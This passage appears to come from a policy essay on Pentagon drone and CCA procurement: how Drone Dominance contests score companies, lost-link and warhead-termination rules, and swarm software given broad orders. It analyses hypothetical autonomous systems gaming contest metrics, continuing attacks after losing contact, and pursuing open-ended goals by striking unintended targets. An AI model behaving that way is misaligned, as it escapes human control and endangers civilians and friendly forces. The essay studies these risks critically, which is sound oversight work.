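Operator feedback should discourage some dangerous behaviour. Pilots flying beside a CCA will complain if it passes within 100 feet of them, as the winning agent in DARPA's 2020 dogfights did with its opponents. They are less likely to notice distant or unreported harm, such as a missile hitting the wrong aircraft 50 miles away. The effect of judging CCAs by combat performance depends on whether the Air Force counts only enemy aircraft destroyed, or also friendly losses, mistaken shots and whether the aircraft obeyed orders to stop in time.

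### How Drone Dominance ranks companies

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones, most of which destroy themselves when they hit their target. Its website describes a plan to spend $1 billion and buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, through four contests called Gauntlets. The Pentagon announces prices and quantities beforehand, so companies compete mainly on how their drones perform and how reliably they can build them.

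The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and early March 2026. Twenty-five companies competed and 11 won orders, according to DroneXL (2026). The Pentagon had told companies that scores would depend mainly on two missions, probably a 10 km strike over open ground and a 1 km strike in a simulated town (DefenseScoop). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that evaluators recorded strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. It also reports that the troops who flew the drones judged whether they would take them into battle. Officials warned that a very capable drone that was hard to use could lose to a simpler one (DefenseScoop, 2026).

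For the second phase, S2MARTS asked for drones for two kinds of mission: striking targets 5 to 20 km away and attacking at close quarters, including inside buildings and tunnels. Companies had to pass a qualifying event flown by their own pilots, then deliver 120 drones on time. Military operators would fly those drones in the Gauntlet itself, in scenarios the companies would not fully know beforehand.

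About five companies in each category were to receive orders, from 8,000 drones for first place down to 4,000 for fifth. A long-range drone costs $4,500, and at least 60% come with a $3,250 munition. Moving up one place adds 1,000 drones and at least 600 munitions, worth about $6.5 million. Finishing fifth instead of sixth is worth at least $25.8 million. A company near that cut-off has a strong reason to pursue every point, and it cannot know beforehand what score will be enough.

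S2MARTS calls performance with degraded radio or satellite navigation, such as under jamming, "paramount". It also gives heavy weight to speed of deployment, mission tempo, strike accuracy and the operator's mental load.

The request does not list wrong hits as a separate item. They might reduce the score for strike accuracy, and the long-range scenarios require operators to "correctly identify" enemy vehicles and command posts. The request also does not mention any credit for correctly breaking off an attack. The Pentagon does not disclose the scoring formula, so it may still give such credit. But companies had to design their drones without knowing whether it would, while they did know that speed and tempo would count.

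A drone that spends an extra half-minute circling for a second look at a doubtful vehicle lowers its tempo. The second look improves accuracy only if some of the vehicles on the test range are decoys, civilian cars or friendly trucks. If everything that looks like a target is one, the second look never helps, and a company does better to remove that behavior. The contents of the test range may therefore matter as much as the published categories.

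The request also lists optional features that could set a drone apart. They include locking on to an object in the camera picture, recognizing targets automatically, and logic that lets a drone "continue its mission after the command link is severed". That phrase covers both a drone that finishes attacking a truck its operator has already locked on to and one that flies to a search area and picks a truck itself. Only the second would need senior review, but the request lists continuing after a lost link as a single desirable feature.

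The Drone Dominance Program's rules for munitions do require a way to stop the weapon. The minimum requirements for a warhead include arming by command, a visible indicator of whether it is armed, and "mission termination or sterilization logic". Sterilizing a warhead means making it unable to explode. Every company has to meet these requirements, so doing so puts none at a competitive disadvantage.

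The requirement doesn't specify what triggers the termination logic, though. A designer could make the warhead safe when a timer runs out, when the operator sends a command, or after the drone misses. Only the timer would reliably stop a drone that had armed its warhead, lost its link and gone on searching. If the requirement specified that a lost link starts a timer, and how long the timer may run, it would limit how long the drone could pursue its goal after losing its link.

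Later rounds changed the conditions somewhat. NSTXL, the consortium that handles the applications, says on its *Drone Dominance* page that a contest added in the summer sought reusable drones that drop bombs. Such a drone can return with its bomb after a doubtful sighting, so breaking off an attack wastes much less than it does with a single-use drone. The third-phase request, which closed on 13 October, came with documents on a software safety programme for armed drones. The programme could be a suitable place for rules on wrong targets and lost links.

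Small error rates matter at this scale. If the Pentagon bought and used 200,000 drones, a hypothetical 1% error rate would mean 2,000 hits on the wrong target. A Gauntlet in which each drone makes a few dozen flights is unlikely to reveal whether the rate is 1% or 3%.

### What remains secret

The public terms of the two purchases differ most in how they treat the loss of the link and what earns money.

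| | CCA | Drone Dominance, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to attack | A human operator, according to the Air Force | A military operator flies the drone; automatic target recognition may help a bid |
| Loss of the link | Not covered in the announcements | Carrying on may help a bid |
| What ends an attack | The operator can withhold approval; later steps not described | The warhead needs termination or sterilization logic, with no stated trigger |
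| What earns money | Operator feedback and combat performance | Rank in the contest, then delivery on time |
| Officially kept secret | The price of each aircraft | The scoring formula |

The price of a CCA is classified, although Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that it is below roughly $30 million. The Drone Dominance formula is withheld. Contracts and test plans that the public cannot see may fill the other gaps, so it would be wrong to infer that nobody has thought about them.

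Some of this secrecy is sensible. An enemy who knew exactly how long a CCA waits after losing its link could exploit that, and companies that knew the whole scoring formula might design drones to score well rather than to fight well. Neither reason prevents the Pentagon from announcing that wrong hits lose points and correct aborts earn them, without disclosing how many. Companies would then have a reason to work on both avoiding wrong hits and aborting correctly, and an enemy would learn very little.

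### One order to many drones

Drone Dominance also favours drones that let one operator control several at once. S2MARTS describes a range of methods, from linking several drones to one controller up to "collaborative or swarm behaviors", and expects them to allow simultaneous strikes and reduce the operator's mental load.

CSIS describes software that would combine sensor reports from hundreds or thousands of machines, keep the machines out of one another's way and assign their tasks. The machines would be made by different companies and owned by different services. CSIS wants the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to provide this software. Drone manufacturers currently tend to supply control software that works only with their own products.

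With this kind of software, the wording of an order largely determines how much the machines decide. The orders below could all go to the same swarm of radar-hunting drones.

| Order | What the commander fixes | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this radar | The target | Which drone goes, by what route and when |
| Attack the three radars at this site | A specific group | Also which drone attacks which radar |
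| Destroy any radar of these types in the valley before noon | Types, area and deadline | Also the individual targets |
| Keep the valley safe for our aircraft | A condition to maintain | Also what counts as a threat, how many drones to use and when to stop |

Under the US directive, the swarm is semi-autonomous in the first two cases and autonomous in the others, unless a person selects the individual targets along the way. The last order also differs from the rest because it has no point of completion. When the drones destroy one radar, another may arrive, so sending more drones can serve the goal for as long as any remain. The software might also calculate that attacking a power station or a road bridge would keep the valley safer than chasing radars. The commander may never have considered these ways of reaching the goal, so this order comes close to open-ended optimization even if each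 drone is quite simple.

Commanders have always given people broad orders because a lieutenant told to keep a valley safe can respond to events that nobody foresaw, and a commander who had to list every target would be too slow. But the lieutenant knows much that the order leaves out, including that the valley's power station supplies a hospital. Software has that knowledge only if someone supplied it or the software learned it, and the software must also apply it correctly under pressure.

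Supervision also gets harder. If 20 drones reach their targets within the same minute, an operator has an average of three seconds to check each target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute for one target. A single approval for the whole group solves the speed problem, but the operator is then approving a plan and may not notice that one of the 20 targets is a school bus.

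CSIS recommends that the military "define a simple problem statement and let industry solve it". This approach is useful for getting good software quickly, but it is bad advice if the problem statement is the whole requirement. CSIS also wants thorough evaluation alongside the software, including tools that let the person responsible for a mission define a good result before anyone uses the system.

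A requirement could go further and make the software refuse to launch anything until the commander had entered an area, an expiry time, a list of permitted targets and a maximum number of drones. The commander could still say "keep the valley safe", but would have to add "until noon, against these types of radar, with no more than ten drones". The software would remain free to choose routes and timing, but it would have to stop at noon even if another radar had just switched on.
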